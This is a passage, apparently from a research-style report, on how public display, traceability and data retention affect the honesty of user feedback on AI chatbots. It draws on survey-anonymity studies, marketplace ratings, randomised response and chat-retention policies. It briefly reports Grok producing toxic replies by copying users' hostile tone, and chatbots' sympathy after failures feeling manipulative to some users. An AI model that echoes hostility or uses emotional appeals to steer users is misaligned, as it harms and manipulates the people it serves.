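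Mireshghallah and colleagues compared posted and logged chats more directly, using 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share, and the logged conversations in WildChat. Explanations, information retrieval and code made up much more of ShareGPT than of WildChat. Story writing was the most common task in WildChat, although a small number of heavy users accounted for much of it, and many of the stories were sexually explicit. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute ShareGPT's different mix to users choosing which conversations to share.

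Personal identifiers, such as names and email addresses, were about as common in WildChat as in ShareGPT. In WildChat, software still detected an identifier in more than 70% of queries after the automatic clean-up. The similar counts don't show that people are just as open in chats they post, because the software flags the name of a fictional character in the same way as the name of the user's ex-husband. It also flagged pieces of computer code as web addresses, which inflated the count for ShareGPT.

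A better measure of openness is whether the conversation touches on something the user would not want known. Nearly 15% of the WildChat sample mentioned a sensitive topic, such as sexual preferences or drug use, apart from any identifiers. Mireshghallah and colleagues didn't measure this in ShareGPT, so the two datasets can't be compared on the measure most relevant to candour. Some people may also have used WildChat to hide from OpenAI while asking for things that OpenAI forbids, which would make private chats look more sensitive than they usually are.

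Posted chats can be very unrepresentative simply because people choose which ones to post. Suppose 5% of a million chats are funny, and people post 2% of the funny ones and 0.1% of the rest. The public would see 1,000 funny chats and 950 others, so funny chats would be 5% of all chats but about half of the posted ones.

Selective posting and performing for an audience are different errors that need different remedies, and a screenshot doesn't show which one occurred. If people wrote their chats sincerely and only later picked some to post, each chat is still good evidence of what its author wanted. A developer who knows the true mix of tasks can give more weight to the kinds people rarely post. But if a user wrote the prompt in order to post the answer, the prompt itself is different, and reweighting can't recover what the user would have asked in private.

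Accidental publication is a third case. The people whose shared ChatGPT links turned up in Google's index in 2025 had chosen to share their chats, but many presumably meant them for a friend or a colleague. Because of that, their chats may be more sincere than most public ones, and it would be wrong to treat them as ordinary public data. The incident could also harm feedback from people whose chats were never exposed, since those who read about it may start to treat every chat as potentially public, even in a channel whose rules haven't changed. A share button that names the audience in plain words, and keeps search engines out unless the user opts in, also protects candour in conversations that nobody shares.

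### Public and private ratings

Evidence about ratings comes largely from marketplaces where people rate each other. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) studied an online labour market where employers rate freelancers after each job. The average public rating rose from 3.74 stars out of 5 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%.

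In April 2013, the site began privately asking employers whether they would hire the freelancer again for a similar project. It told them that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see the answer. The same employers still gave public star ratings for the same jobs, so one can compare the two.

| Private answer | Share of employers | Share of these who publicly gave more than 4.75 stars |
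|---|---|---|
| Definitely yes | 65.7% | 95.7% |
| Probably yes | 19.4% | 71.3% |
| Probably not | 8.3% | 34.3% |
| Definitely not | 6.6% | 15.7% |

Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the person again, 28.4% gave four stars or more in public. Employers almost never praised someone privately and criticized them publicly.

Combining the rows shows that about 95% of the near-perfect public ratings came from employers who were also positive in private. But about a quarter of the employers who were negative in private had also given a near-perfect public rating. A developer with similar data would have a fairly accurate picture of satisfied users but would miss many of the dissatisfied ones, from whom it could learn the most.

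The two questions differed in wording as well as visibility. The public rating averaged six scores for things like skill, communication and keeping to schedule, and an employer might honestly score someone well on most of them without wanting to hire them again. A later change avoids this problem. By then employers were giving a private score from 0 to 10, and in March 2015 the site announced it would publish each freelancer's average. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that freelancers couldn't work out who had given each one.

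Private scores began to rise immediately. The written comments, which had been public all along, did not become noticeably warmer, so better work probably doesn't explain the rise. Filippas and colleagues used the comments to predict the scores. After the change, actual scores exceeded the predictions by an average of 0.13 points more than before, and the gap kept growing by about 0.011 points a month. At that rate, the average score would reach the top of the scale in about seven years, although they note that the growth might slow.

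The early effect was small, about 8% of a standard deviation, so a company that made ratings public for two weeks and compared averages might conclude that visibility hardly matters. The large gap in the older public ratings took years to build up, as each rise in the average made the same number of stars look worse.

Filippas and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. After bad work, an employer gives a falsely good rating if

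b ≤ c × Δw

where b is what the employer gains from telling the truth, Δw is the income the freelancer loses because of a bad rating, and c is the fraction of that loss that comes back to the employer, as guilt, complaints or refusal to cooperate. Let b be 1, Δw be 10 and c be 0.2. Honesty then costs the employer 2 and gains 1, so the employer inflates the rating. If the rating is private and has no consequences, Δw is zero and the employer tells the truth. The site could also have restored honesty by bringing c below 0.1, and hiding each rater among five was an attempt to do that. The rise in scores suggests that it didn't work for everyone.

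Airbnb hosts and guests review each other. Each review used to appear as soon as its author submitted it, so the second reviewer could respond to the first. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2018) reports an experiment in which Airbnb hid reviews from some users until both sides had written one. This made it impossible to retaliate within the reviews, as Fradkin explained in INFORMS's *New Research Highlights Motivations of Reviewers* (2021).

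People in the hidden group wrote more reviews, retaliated less, returned fewer favours and gave lower ratings overall. The drop in retaliation implies that some of the negative feedback under the old rules was insincere, like some of the praise, so a developer can't assume that harsher ratings are always more honest.

Under both sets of rules, the reviews eventually became public. The experiment therefore measures the effect of seeing the other person's review first, and provides little evidence about what people would write if nobody else ever read it. More honest feedback also doesn't automatically lead to better decisions, since the change didn't reduce adverse selection, the problem of poor hosts or guests getting bookings because others can't tell them from good ones.

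### Retaliation, kindness and herding when the rated party is an AI

An employer's rating of a freelancer can be influenced by fear of retaliation if the freelancer might complain, by kindness if a bad rating would reduce the freelancer's income, and by herding, the tendency to follow earlier ratings. Filippas and colleagues have survey evidence for the first two: some employers said they feared retaliation, and others said they didn't want to harm the freelancer. One in five had felt pressure to leave more positive public feedback. The batches of five should have removed most of the fear of being identified, so the rise that followed suggests kindness, or a vaguer fear that a low score would somehow have consequences for them.

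Users probably rarely fear the chatbot. It can't refuse to work for them or write them a bad review, although some might wonder whether a chatbot with memory will behave differently after a complaint. They could more reasonably fear the company, for instance after rating a reply to a request that breaks the company's rules. When feedback is public, the threat comes from bystanders. Someone who criticises Grok's answer about vaccines may get hostile replies from people who liked it.

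People may rate kindly when a bad rating would hurt someone, but a thumbs-down takes no income from a chatbot. The model by Filippas and colleagues accordingly predicts little inflation when people rate products, and they point out that product ratings are indeed lower and more varied. But they also describe a travel site where fewer people left bad reviews after hotels began replying to them, although the hotels were no better. A reply may remind reviewers that somebody reads what they write. A chatbot replies to everything, often with an apology, and Meta's users gave hearts to messages that said goodbye warmly. People are therefore likely to be somewhat polite to chatbots even in private, and hiding the rating from other people won't remove that politeness. A rating form that appears outside the conversation, and doesn't thank or apologise in the chatbot's voice, might reduce it.

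Herding requires only that people see earlier votes before they cast their own, so it can happen even when the rated party has no feelings. Suppose each user, judging alone, picks the better of two replies 70% of the time, and everyone from the third voter on copies the first two if those agree. The first two will both be right 49% of the time and both be wrong 9% of the time. When they agree, they will therefore be wrong about 16% of the time, and further votes won't correct the result. If a hundred people voted independently, the majority would almost never be wrong.

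Ordinary thumbs buttons avoid this because nobody sees how others voted on the same reply. Arena's blind vote also stops a famous name from swaying the voter directly. Likes on Grok's public replies have neither protection, and they depend heavily on how many people happened to see the thread. Migliarini and colleagues estimate that, within the same conversation, Grok's posts get 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. Their comparison accounts for how popular each thread is but not for who voted first.

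Likes would have another problem even if people voted independently. The person who asked Grok a question can judge whether the answer helped, but an onlooker may like it because they agree with it or enjoy seeing the other side lose the argument. A reward model trained on those likes would learn which answers please a crowd, when the developer wanted to know which ones satisfied the person who asked.

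### What a public channel can do better

Public channels are still useful, partly because outsiders can inspect them. Migliarini and colleagues screened Grok's replies for toxic language and reviewed the 366 that the software had flagged, about 0.09% of the total. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because X may have removed the worst replies before the team collected them. They found that most of the toxic replies followed requests to adopt a character or came from Grok copying a user's hostile tone. A similar check of private chats would depend on the company or on users willing to donate their histories.

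Another argument for letting other people see the conversation is that they can correct mistakes in it. An ordinary user who receives a confident but false answer in private may never learn that it's false. In a shared thread, someone who knows better can object, which provides useful feedback that the original user couldn't have given.

Grok's replies get a median of 44 impressions, so few of them reach anyone who could correct them. Bobek and colleagues also looked at Community Notes, which volunteers use to attach corrections to posts on X. Of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, 4.9% received a note, and volunteers rated only 18.8% of the notes helpful enough to display. The median helpful note took 21 hours to arrive, while Grok typically answered within three minutes. Posts that drew more questions to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful note. Because these notes correct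 the original posts and not Grok's answers, they are only indirect evidence, but they suggest that public visibility alone brings little correction. Bobek and colleagues propose using questions to Grok to help identify posts that need checking, which would make use of the public requests without treating them as ratings.

Seeing other people's requests can also help users say what they want. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees used to tell the chatbot to "shorten the text". After seeing a co-user ask for a specific number of characters, they began to ask for cuts of 30% or 50%. The developer learns more from a specific request, and from a complaint about its result, than from a vague one. A shared account can therefore make requests clearer but less candid. A gallery of examples that users have knowingly contributed could offer much of the same benefit without exposing anyone's history.

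Public feedback is hardest to replace when the assistant is meant to serve a group. A reply in a family chat or a work channel has several readers who may want different things, and private one-to-one chats contain almost no information about how to balance their wants. Someone who tags Grok so that everyone in the thread can read a fact-check has a real purpose, but it depends on other people seeing the exchange. The developer of a public fact-checker needs requests like this, but training a private assistant on them would be a mistake.

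Even in a group thread, the rating doesn't have to be as public as the conversation. Employers on the labour market gave public stars and private answers about the same job, and their private answers revealed dissatisfaction that didn't show in the stars. A developer could likewise privately ask the person who made the request and a few other readers whether the AI's answer helped, and show nobody the results until they have responded.

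## Deciding whether an answer can be traced to a person

A developer can hide a rating from every other user and still know who gave it. A thumbs-down is usually linked to an account, and the accompanying conversation may name the user's employer or illness. Survey researchers have studied for decades how being identifiable affects people's answers, mostly by asking about drugs, sex and cheating under different conditions, and the best studies also checked whether the answers were true.

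*Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007) reviewed this research and found that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer, or to avoid trouble from third parties who might learn what they said. Removing the interviewer helps with the embarrassment, and making answers untraceable helps with the worry about third parties. *Determinants of social desirability bias in sensitive surveys* (Krumpal, 2011) notes that some people have a stable need for approval, so some misreporting will probably remain after both changes.

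Both fears could affect a thumbs-down on advice about drinking, but they have little to do with one on a spreadsheet formula. Rating a chat sends it to the company, so a worried user can choose not to rate it. Traceability therefore probably affects which conversations people rate, and what they type in them, more than whether they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### Anonymity and confidentiality

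A feedback channel is anonymous if nobody, including the developer, can connect an answer to a person. It is confidential if the developer could connect them but promises not to reveal who gave the answer. Anthropic separates rated chats from the user's ID, which is closer to confidentiality because the rating comes from a known account and the user has to trust the company to remove the link.

People can be far more willing to admit misconduct when their answers are anonymous than when they are only promised confidentiality. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*, gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and knew independently whether 79 of them had cheated. Of those who had, 25% admitted it when promised confidentiality and 74% admitted it when the questionnaire was anonymous. Telling students that a behaviour was common or rare made no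 difference. Both percentages are imprecise because they come from at most 79 students, but a gap of 49 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

A student who admits to cheating risks punishment, and a researcher's promise may not seem like much protection. Nobody punishes a user for disliking a summary, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are unlikely to show anything like a 49-point effect. The result is more relevant to written feedback, where someone explaining why a reply about medication was unhelpful might have to admit that they stopped taking theirs.

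### Graduates whose grades were on record

Many studies assume that more confessions mean more honesty. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) tested this assumption in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*. They randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, asked about good and bad parts of their academic record, and compared the answers with the university's files. Graduates using the web form reported more sensitive information, and did so more accurately, than those who spoke to an interviewer. Results for the automated telephone system fell in between.

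*Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) quotes some of the error rates. Among graduates who had received an unsatisfactory grade, 33% denied it to the telephone interviewer and 20% denied it online. Among those with a poor grade average, more than four in five denied it on the telephone and about six in ten denied it online.

Most graduates with poor averages gave a false answer even when no human asked the question. Some may have misremembered, and others may have worried about who would see their answers. The researchers had to link each answer to a student record, so they could trace the answers in all three groups. Kreuter and colleagues therefore measured the effect of removing the interviewer, while Ong and Weiss measured the effect of removing the link to a name. Ordinary chatbot feedback has no human interviewer, so it already has most of the benefit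 that Kreuter and colleagues found.

A more private method can also lead fewer people to respond. In *Nonresponse error, measurement error, and mode of data collection*, Sakshaug, Yan and Tourangeau (2010) used an alumni survey with the same three methods to study a possible trade-off between misreporting and failure to respond. A company that tests an anonymous form should count how many people abandon it as well as review the answers from those who finish.

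### Answers on computer and on paper

Even without an interviewer, people may answer differently on paper than on a computer. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) combined 460 comparisons between paper and computer questionnaires that people filled in themselves. The data came from 48 samples totaling 125,672 people, mostly adolescents and young adults.

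For each behaviour, they divided the share of people who admitted it on a computer by the share who admitted it on paper. They call the result an odds ratio, but it is a ratio of proportions. The overall ratio was 1.19, so if 10% of people admit something on paper, about 12% admit it on a computer.

| Behaviour | Computer share divided by paper share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.19 | 1.11 to 1.28 |
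| Substance use | 1.17 | 1.07 to 1.26 |
| Sexual behaviour | 1.29 | 1.12 to 1.51 |
| Delinquency | 1.14 | 0.98 to 1.35 |
| Being a victim of abuse, or attempting suicide | 1.07 | 0.96 to 1.20 |

Computers helped more with the most sensitive behaviours. In the American samples, Gnambs and Kaspar's model predicted a ratio of 1.63 for highly sensitive behaviours, such as using heroin, and 1.43 for less sensitive ones, such as smoking. The predicted ratio was also higher for people who answered alone (1.61) than for people who took the survey in groups (1.18). These predictions are for particular years and ages, so they are comparable with each other but not with the overall ratio of 1.19.

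An earlier meta-analysis by Richman and colleagues (1999) covered 673 effects and found almost no overall difference between computer and paper. The two results can be reconciled because they concern different topics. Richman and colleagues studied personality questionnaires and social desirability scales, where an honest answer might be mildly unflattering, while Gnambs and Kaspar chose behaviours that could get a person arrested or shamed. People have more reason to hide heroin use than a short temper, so there is more misreporting that using a computer can prevent.

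Gnambs and Kaspar also left out any survey that could link answers to individuals, because earlier research, including Richman and colleagues', had found that computers made a difference only when people answered anonymously. Most chatbot feedback comes from people who have logged in, so the meta-analysis is not evidence that typing into a computer makes them more candid. The near-zero result is also the better guide to ratings, because clicking a thumbs-down, like admitting to a short temper, is much less sensitive than admitting to heroin use.

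One possible reason the computer helps even when both questionnaires are anonymous is that someone has to collect the paper one and might glance at it. In one experiment that Gnambs and Kaspar discuss, people thought the two were equally anonymous but expected fewer people to see what they entered on the computer. Novelty may also have contributed. The predicted ratio fell from 1.25 in 1995 to 1.08 in 2000, as computers became familiar, then rose to 1.19 in 2005, when web surveys were spreading. If candour depends on how people think about a technology at the time, results from early chatbots may not last either.

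The extra admissions seem to be mostly true. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a study that checked reported drug use against biological tests and found that answers on a computer were more accurate than answers on paper. But few studies have made such checks.

### When a name makes the answer better

Anonymity also removes a reason to answer carefully, because people will never have to stand by what they said. Gnambs and Kaspar cite Lelkes and colleagues (2012), who found that people under full anonymity tended to report more undesirable behaviour, but that their reports were less accurate.

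Both findings can be true. Suppose ten people each had 12 drinks last week. If their names are on the form, they might all say 8. If the form is anonymous, they might guess without counting and give answers from 5 to 20 that average 12. The anonymous average is right, but many of the individual answers are further from the truth than 8.

People sometimes answer more accurately because they know somebody will check. When Hanmer, Banks and White told respondents in a nationally representative American survey that their answers about voting would be compared with public records, fewer people falsely claimed to have voted. This works because public records show who voted, but no record shows whether a user really liked a reply. A developer could tell users that it will check factual complaints, such as "this code crashes", by running the code. But such warnings might also discourage honest users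 who aren't sure of their facts.

Some evidence also conflicts with the simple idea that people are more honest when they feel more distant from the person asking. In *Causes of Mode Effects*, Roberts and Jäckle (2012) analysed an experiment that randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or to one of two face-to-face interviews, with or without cards listing the possible answers. The cards made no difference, but people interviewed by telephone gave more socially desirable answers than people interviewed face to face.

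Roberts and Jäckle had considered this possibility in advance. An interviewer in the room can build trust and convince people that the survey is legitimate, which is harder for a stranger on the phone. On this account, people think about what will happen to their answers as well as who is listening. Kreuter and colleagues' result fits too, because people feel embarrassed in front of a telephone interviewer they have little reason to trust, and a web form spares them that embarrassment. A developer who wants candid feedback may gain as much from credibly explaining who will read it as from removing names.

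Between named accounts and full anonymity, the developer can give each person a random code, which links ratings from the same person without storing a name. The developer can then notice when someone always picks the reply on the left and give those votes less weight. Full anonymity makes it harder to do this, or to deal with people who use the feedback box for abuse. A code probably does little to make people more careful, since they still don't have to defend their answers. A code that links many conversations also makes it easier to work out who the person is, because one chat may mention their town and another their job.

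### Opinions are not confessions

Nearly all of the evidence above concerns embarrassing facts about the respondent, whereas ratings are opinions about something else. Some evidence suggests that people are not fully candid in their ratings either, at least when a human asks for them.

The Pew Research Center found that the share of people who said they were satisfied with their family was 18 percentage points higher on the telephone than online, according to *social desirability bias and mode effect*, an article from ICMA, an association of local-government managers. Customer surveys show a similar gap. According to Quirk's, a market-research magazine, 5% to 20% more people report high satisfaction to a telephone interviewer than on a questionnaire on a computer disk that they complete alone. People typing alone were also more likely to mention specific frustrations, and wrote more about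 them.

The use of disks shows that this evidence is old, and a trade magazine isn't the strongest source. But the pattern matches the private and public ratings that employers gave freelancers. It implies that a company shouldn't have an employee ring users to ask how they liked the chatbot, or should at least expect the scores to be too high. It is much weaker evidence about whether removing the account name from a thumbs-down would change anything, because both comparisons removed the interviewer as well as the name.

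Even anonymity and privacy together don't always produce honest opinions. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found that people under-reported both being gay or bisexual and holding anti-gay views, even in anonymous and very private conditions. Users have little reason to hide that they dislike a chatbot's summary, because that isn't socially unacceptable. They have more reason to hide a rating that reveals an unpopular moral view, such as a thumbs-up for a reply that insults a minority.

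The case for anonymity is therefore weaker for ratings than for confessions. In the study by Ong and Weiss, anonymity raised the share of cheaters who admitted cheating by 49 percentage points. It would have to make many answers careless to cancel that gain. But if only a few dissatisfied users click thumbs-up out of politeness, anonymity can correct only those few ratings, and a small rise in carelessness would cancel the benefit.

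Suppose 70% of raters are satisfied. With names attached, 20% of the dissatisfied raters click thumbs-up to be polite, and 2% of all raters click at random. Without names, only 5% of the dissatisfied raters click thumbs-up to be polite, but 15% of all raters click at random.

| | With names | Without names |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up among all ratings (true figure 70%) | 75.5% | 68.3% |
| Ratings that are wrong | 6.9% | 8.8% |

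In this example, the anonymous channel gives the company a more accurate average, but more of the individual ratings are wrong. It is the better choice for a company that only wants to know how satisfied people are. The choice is harder for training a reward model. Random clicks affect good and bad replies alike, so they mostly weaken the signal. Polite clicks may cluster on replies that apologise warmly, which would train the reward model to favour apologies. A smaller number of polite errors could therefore do more damage than a larger number of careless ones. The percentages here are invented, and a company would need to measure its own.

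### Whether an AI counts as an interviewer

Unlike a rating button, a chatbot converses with the user. If people treat the chatbot as a person who might judge them, feedback given in conversation could have the same bias as feedback given to an interviewer.

In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had an animated character interview people about their health. A human operated the character for some participants, and software operated it for others. Separately, the researchers varied whether participants believed a human or a computer was in control. Those who believed they were talking to a computer reported less resistance to disclosing things about themselves and less effort to manage the impression they made. Whether a human was actually in control affected only how usable participants found the system.

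The same group described research with this design in a second paper, led by Lucas. Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor* reports that the study recruited 239 adults for a simulated clinic appointment. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that people disclosed more when told they were speaking only to a computer, and that the researchers attributed this to "the sense that no one is observing or judging". The two papers have overlapping teams and almost the same title, so it is safer to treat them as one piece of evidence than as independent confirmations.

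If the virtual interviewer's advantage comes from users' belief that no human is listening, it also depends on what they think happens to the chat afterwards. Participants in the lab only had to believe that this was true at that moment. But someone who reads Google's notice that trained reviewers may see Gemini feedback has good reason to believe that a human will read it later. The advantage might then shrink, even though the software is the same, and the company can't honestly restore it by hiding the fact that people review the feedback.

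People seem to open up to chatbots for more than one reason. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users who had at some point felt that a chatbot was empathetic. Almost all said they shared more when they perceived empathy, in some cases about grief or trauma. They opened up because the chatbot seemed to understand their situation in depth and responded without judgment, though they didn't generally think it cared about them.

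Participants disagreed about whether it helped that the chatbot was artificial. One felt less embarrassed because the chatbot was only a computer program. Another would be less willing to discuss trauma if the chatbot seemed "too fake or robotic". A few assumed that the makers of an empathetic chatbot would protect their data better, which doesn't follow. One said that a friendly chatbot could lead people to reveal identifying details without noticing. A developer shouldn't try to increase that kind of candour, because the user hasn't really decided to disclose anything.

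A few of the interview participants felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then sympathised with their frustration. One of them said this made her less open. After giving a wrong answer, a chatbot should therefore probably ask what was wrong with the answer, without commenting on the user's feelings.

This study relied on what people remembered, had no comparison group, and recruited only people who had perceived empathy. All 21 also used chatbots for therapy or companionship. The study is decent evidence about why some people disclose more, but it doesn't show how much more they disclose, or whether people who mostly use chatbots for work do the same.

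Researchers have also begun to use AI to conduct ordinary surveys. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), an AI interviewer phoned people and asked about topics including personal finances, crime and violence. Most respondents to a follow-up survey said they were at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human, but nobody in the first wave and only six people in the second said they were more comfortable with the AI. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, recommends them for sensitive topics such as money and sexuality, where people might be less candid with a human.

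A survey about how comfortable people felt can't show whether they told the truth or what they left out. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), participants answered a questionnaire about their experience of the AI interview, but there was no group with a human interviewer, and the paper doesn't treat their answers as evidence that the interviews were complete or accurate. People may also put little effort into answering an AI interviewer. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment on privacy controls in an interview chatbot with 188 paid participants, excluded 11 entries for problems such as one-word, irrelevant or unintelligible answers.

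None of this research covers the situation that matters most for feedback, in which the chatbot asks about itself. The virtual interviewer asked about the patient's health. A person might tell a chatbot about their drinking because they don't expect to be judged, but still soften their criticism of its advice out of politeness. A study could test this by randomly assigning users to answer the same question about a reply either in the chat or on a separate form.

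### Adding noise on purpose

Anonymity requires people to trust that nobody will trace their answers. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response, a method that needs less trust. It protects each person by using chance to make any single answer unreliable, and researchers can correct for this when they estimate results for the whole group.

Suppose a university wants to know how many students used a chatbot to cheat in an exam. Each student privately spins a spinner, which lands on "Did you cheat?" with probability p and on "Did you not cheat?" otherwise, and then answers that question. The researcher sees only a yes or a no, and doesn't know which question the student answered.

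Let π be the true share of students who cheated, and λ the share who say yes. A yes can come from a cheater who got the first question or from an honest student who got the second, so

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With p = 0.75 and 40% of students saying yes, the estimated share who cheated is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%. A student who says yes has only about a 56% chance of having cheated, so a yes would be weak evidence for a disciplinary committee.

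The cost is precision. With n students, the variance of the estimate is

λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)

In this example, the variance is 0.24/(0.25n), or 0.96/n. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, it would be π(1 − π)/n, or 0.21/n. Randomised response therefore has about 4.6 times the variance, so a thousand randomised answers give about the same precision as 220 honest direct ones. With a thousand answers, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points for randomised response and 1.4 for honest direct answers.

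This tradeoff is worthwhile for questions about cheating. In the study by Ong and Weiss, only 25% of cheaters admitted it when asked directly under confidentiality. At that rate, a direct survey of a group in which 30% had cheated would find only 7.5%, and adding respondents would not correct the error.

The answer changes if people are already nearly honest. Suppose users are asked whether they were dissatisfied, the true share is again 30%, and only 5% of the dissatisfied users say they were satisfied. The direct estimate is then too low by 1.5 points on average. With a thousand users, its typical error, combining this bias with chance, is about 2.1 points, compared with 3.1 for randomised response. The two methods are equally accurate at about 3,400 users. Above that, randomised response is better, because its error keeps shrinking while the bias of the direct question remains. A company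 with millions of ratings could easily tolerate the noise, so the main question is whether users would understand the protection and answer more honestly because of it.

The method works only if people follow the spinner, and a student who never cheated may refuse to say yes when the spinner lands on that answer. In surveys of student misconduct, estimates have varied a lot between versions of the technique, and some of the higher ones may include false admissions by people who misread the instructions.

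### Private preference labels

Software can randomize ratings for users. The user clicks the thumb they mean, and their device sends the true rating with probability 0.75 and the opposite rating otherwise. Users don't have to follow instructions for randomizing, so they can't misread them, but they do have to trust that the software really adds the noise.

Computer scientists call this kind of protection local differential privacy, "local" because the noise is added before the company receives the data. A method satisfies it at level ε if, for any two true answers a person might hold, no report is more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other. A smaller ε means more privacy. When p is 0.75, a dissatisfied user is three times as likely as a satisfied one to send a thumbs-down, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

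If 30% of users are dissatisfied, the choice of p has these effects:

| Chance of sending the true rating | ε | Chance that a thumbs-down is genuine | Variance compared with honest direct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 39% | 30 times |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 56% | 4.6 times |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 79% | 1.7 times |

The same method works for a choice between two replies. In the contract example, the Bradley–Terry model gave reply A a 73% chance of winning when its score was 1 point higher. After the device flips a quarter of the votes, A wins only about 62% of the time. A reward model trained on these votes without correcting for the flips would estimate a gap of about 0.47 between the scores instead of 1.

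The developer can correct this because it knows the flipping rate. It trains the reward model to predict the reported vote instead of the true one:

P(report says A) = 0.25 + 0.5 × P(A preferred to B)

With enough votes, the gap returns to 1. For this pair, the developer needs about 4.8 times as many votes to estimate the gap equally well. Careless clicking is harder to correct this way because nobody knows its rate, which may differ between tasks.

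Repeated ratings weaken the protection. If someone rates the same reply ten times and the device randomizes each rating separately, the majority will usually reveal what they think. The device can avoid this by randomizing the rating once and sending the same result every time. But ten ratings of different replies to the same kind of request could still reveal a pattern. In the worst case their ε values add up, so ten ratings with an ε of 1.1 each have a total of 11.

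A more basic limit is that the noise hides only the vote, not the conversation. The user asking about drinking could deny giving the thumbs-down, but the company would still have their account of how much they drink. Private labels make most sense when the developer wrote the prompt and sends both replies to volunteers, because the vote is then the only new thing it learns about them. They could also suit a workplace where staff rate a chatbot that their manager chose, provided the manager can't read the chats. In an ordinary consumer chat, the company would better protect a user with something to hide by accepting the rating without the conversation, although a rating alone can't train a reward model to tell one reply from another.

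## Deciding how long the record is kept

A user who has told a chatbot how much they drink probably cares more about how long the company keeps the conversation than about who can see the rating.

Companies handle chat retention in four main ways. They can keep a chat until the user deletes it. They can delete it after a fixed period. Google, for example, deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. They can offer temporary chats, which they leave out of the user's history and delete within days or weeks. Or they can process the chat so that their own staff can't read it, and then keep nothing.

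Several copies of one chat can also be kept for different lengths of time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a Claude user deletes a chat, it disappears from their history immediately and from the company's storage within 30 days. If the user allows training, the company may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If its safety systems flag the chat, it may keep the text for two years and their scores for seven. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but can't remove it from a model already trained on it.

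The other companies have similar exceptions. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their own copy. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company erases a deleted chat within 30 days unless it has already separated the chat from the account or needs it for security or legal reasons. Users therefore can't tell from an empty chat history what the company still has.

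### What temporary chats promise

The table lists terms that companies published in 2026. The terms for Grok come from *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), which compares five chatbots' policies as of February.

| Mode | How long the company may keep it | Who may read it | Used for training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Authorised staff and contractors; some employers | Not unless the user saves it as a regular chat |
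| Gemini temporary chat | 72 hours | Human reviewers, for safety | No |
| Claude incognito chat | 30 days by default; Enterprise customers can extend this | Anthropic, for safety; owners of work accounts | No |
| Grok private chat | About 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions | Authorised personnel | No |
| Meta AI incognito chat | Not saved | Only the user, according to Meta | No saved chat to train on |

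For the fifth chatbot, DeepSeek, Christakis found a stated right to opt out of training but no clear explanation of where the setting is.

The word "incognito" could mislead people at work. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can export these chats with the rest of the organisation's data. If an employee uses one to ask about a difficult manager, the chat won't appear in their own history, but their employer could still read it.

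Meta's mode differs most from the others. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) describes a chat on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app that even Meta can't read. The chat uses confidential computing, in which the text is readable only inside a protected part of the server that the server's operator can't look into. Christakis notes that Apple has used a similar design for its AI features since 2024.

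Users still have to trust that the protected part runs the software Meta describes. Outsiders are supposed to be able to check this through public logs hosted by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. But TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the logs in May and found 30 still in their starting state and 10 not set up. This casts doubt on whether outsiders could check the system at the time, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

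The design also hides problems from people who might fix them. eWeek's *WhatsApp's Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* asks who can scrutinise an assistant when the company can't see what users asked. Meta can test the model on prompts its own staff write, but it will find out about dangerous advice in real chats only if someone complains.

### The cost of a believable promise

A company that promises deletion and keeps its word gets little or no training data from the chats in which people are most open. Suppose 1,000 people want advice about their drinking, and the company adds a temporary chat to a service that previously logged everything:

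| What people do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ask candidly in a logged chat | 400 | 200 |
| Understate their drinking in a logged chat | 300 | 100 |
| Ask candidly in a temporary chat | 0 | 650 |
| Don't ask | 300 | 50 |

The number of people who get advice based on the truth rises from 400 to 850, but the company has only half as many candid chats to train on. The share of logged chats that are candid also rises, from 57% to 67%. Someone who saw only the logs might think the logged channel had made people more honest, when in fact many people had left it.

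These numbers are invented. The real loss depends on how many users of temporary chats would otherwise have asked the same thing in a logged chat. A company could estimate this by first offering temporary chats to a random half of its users.

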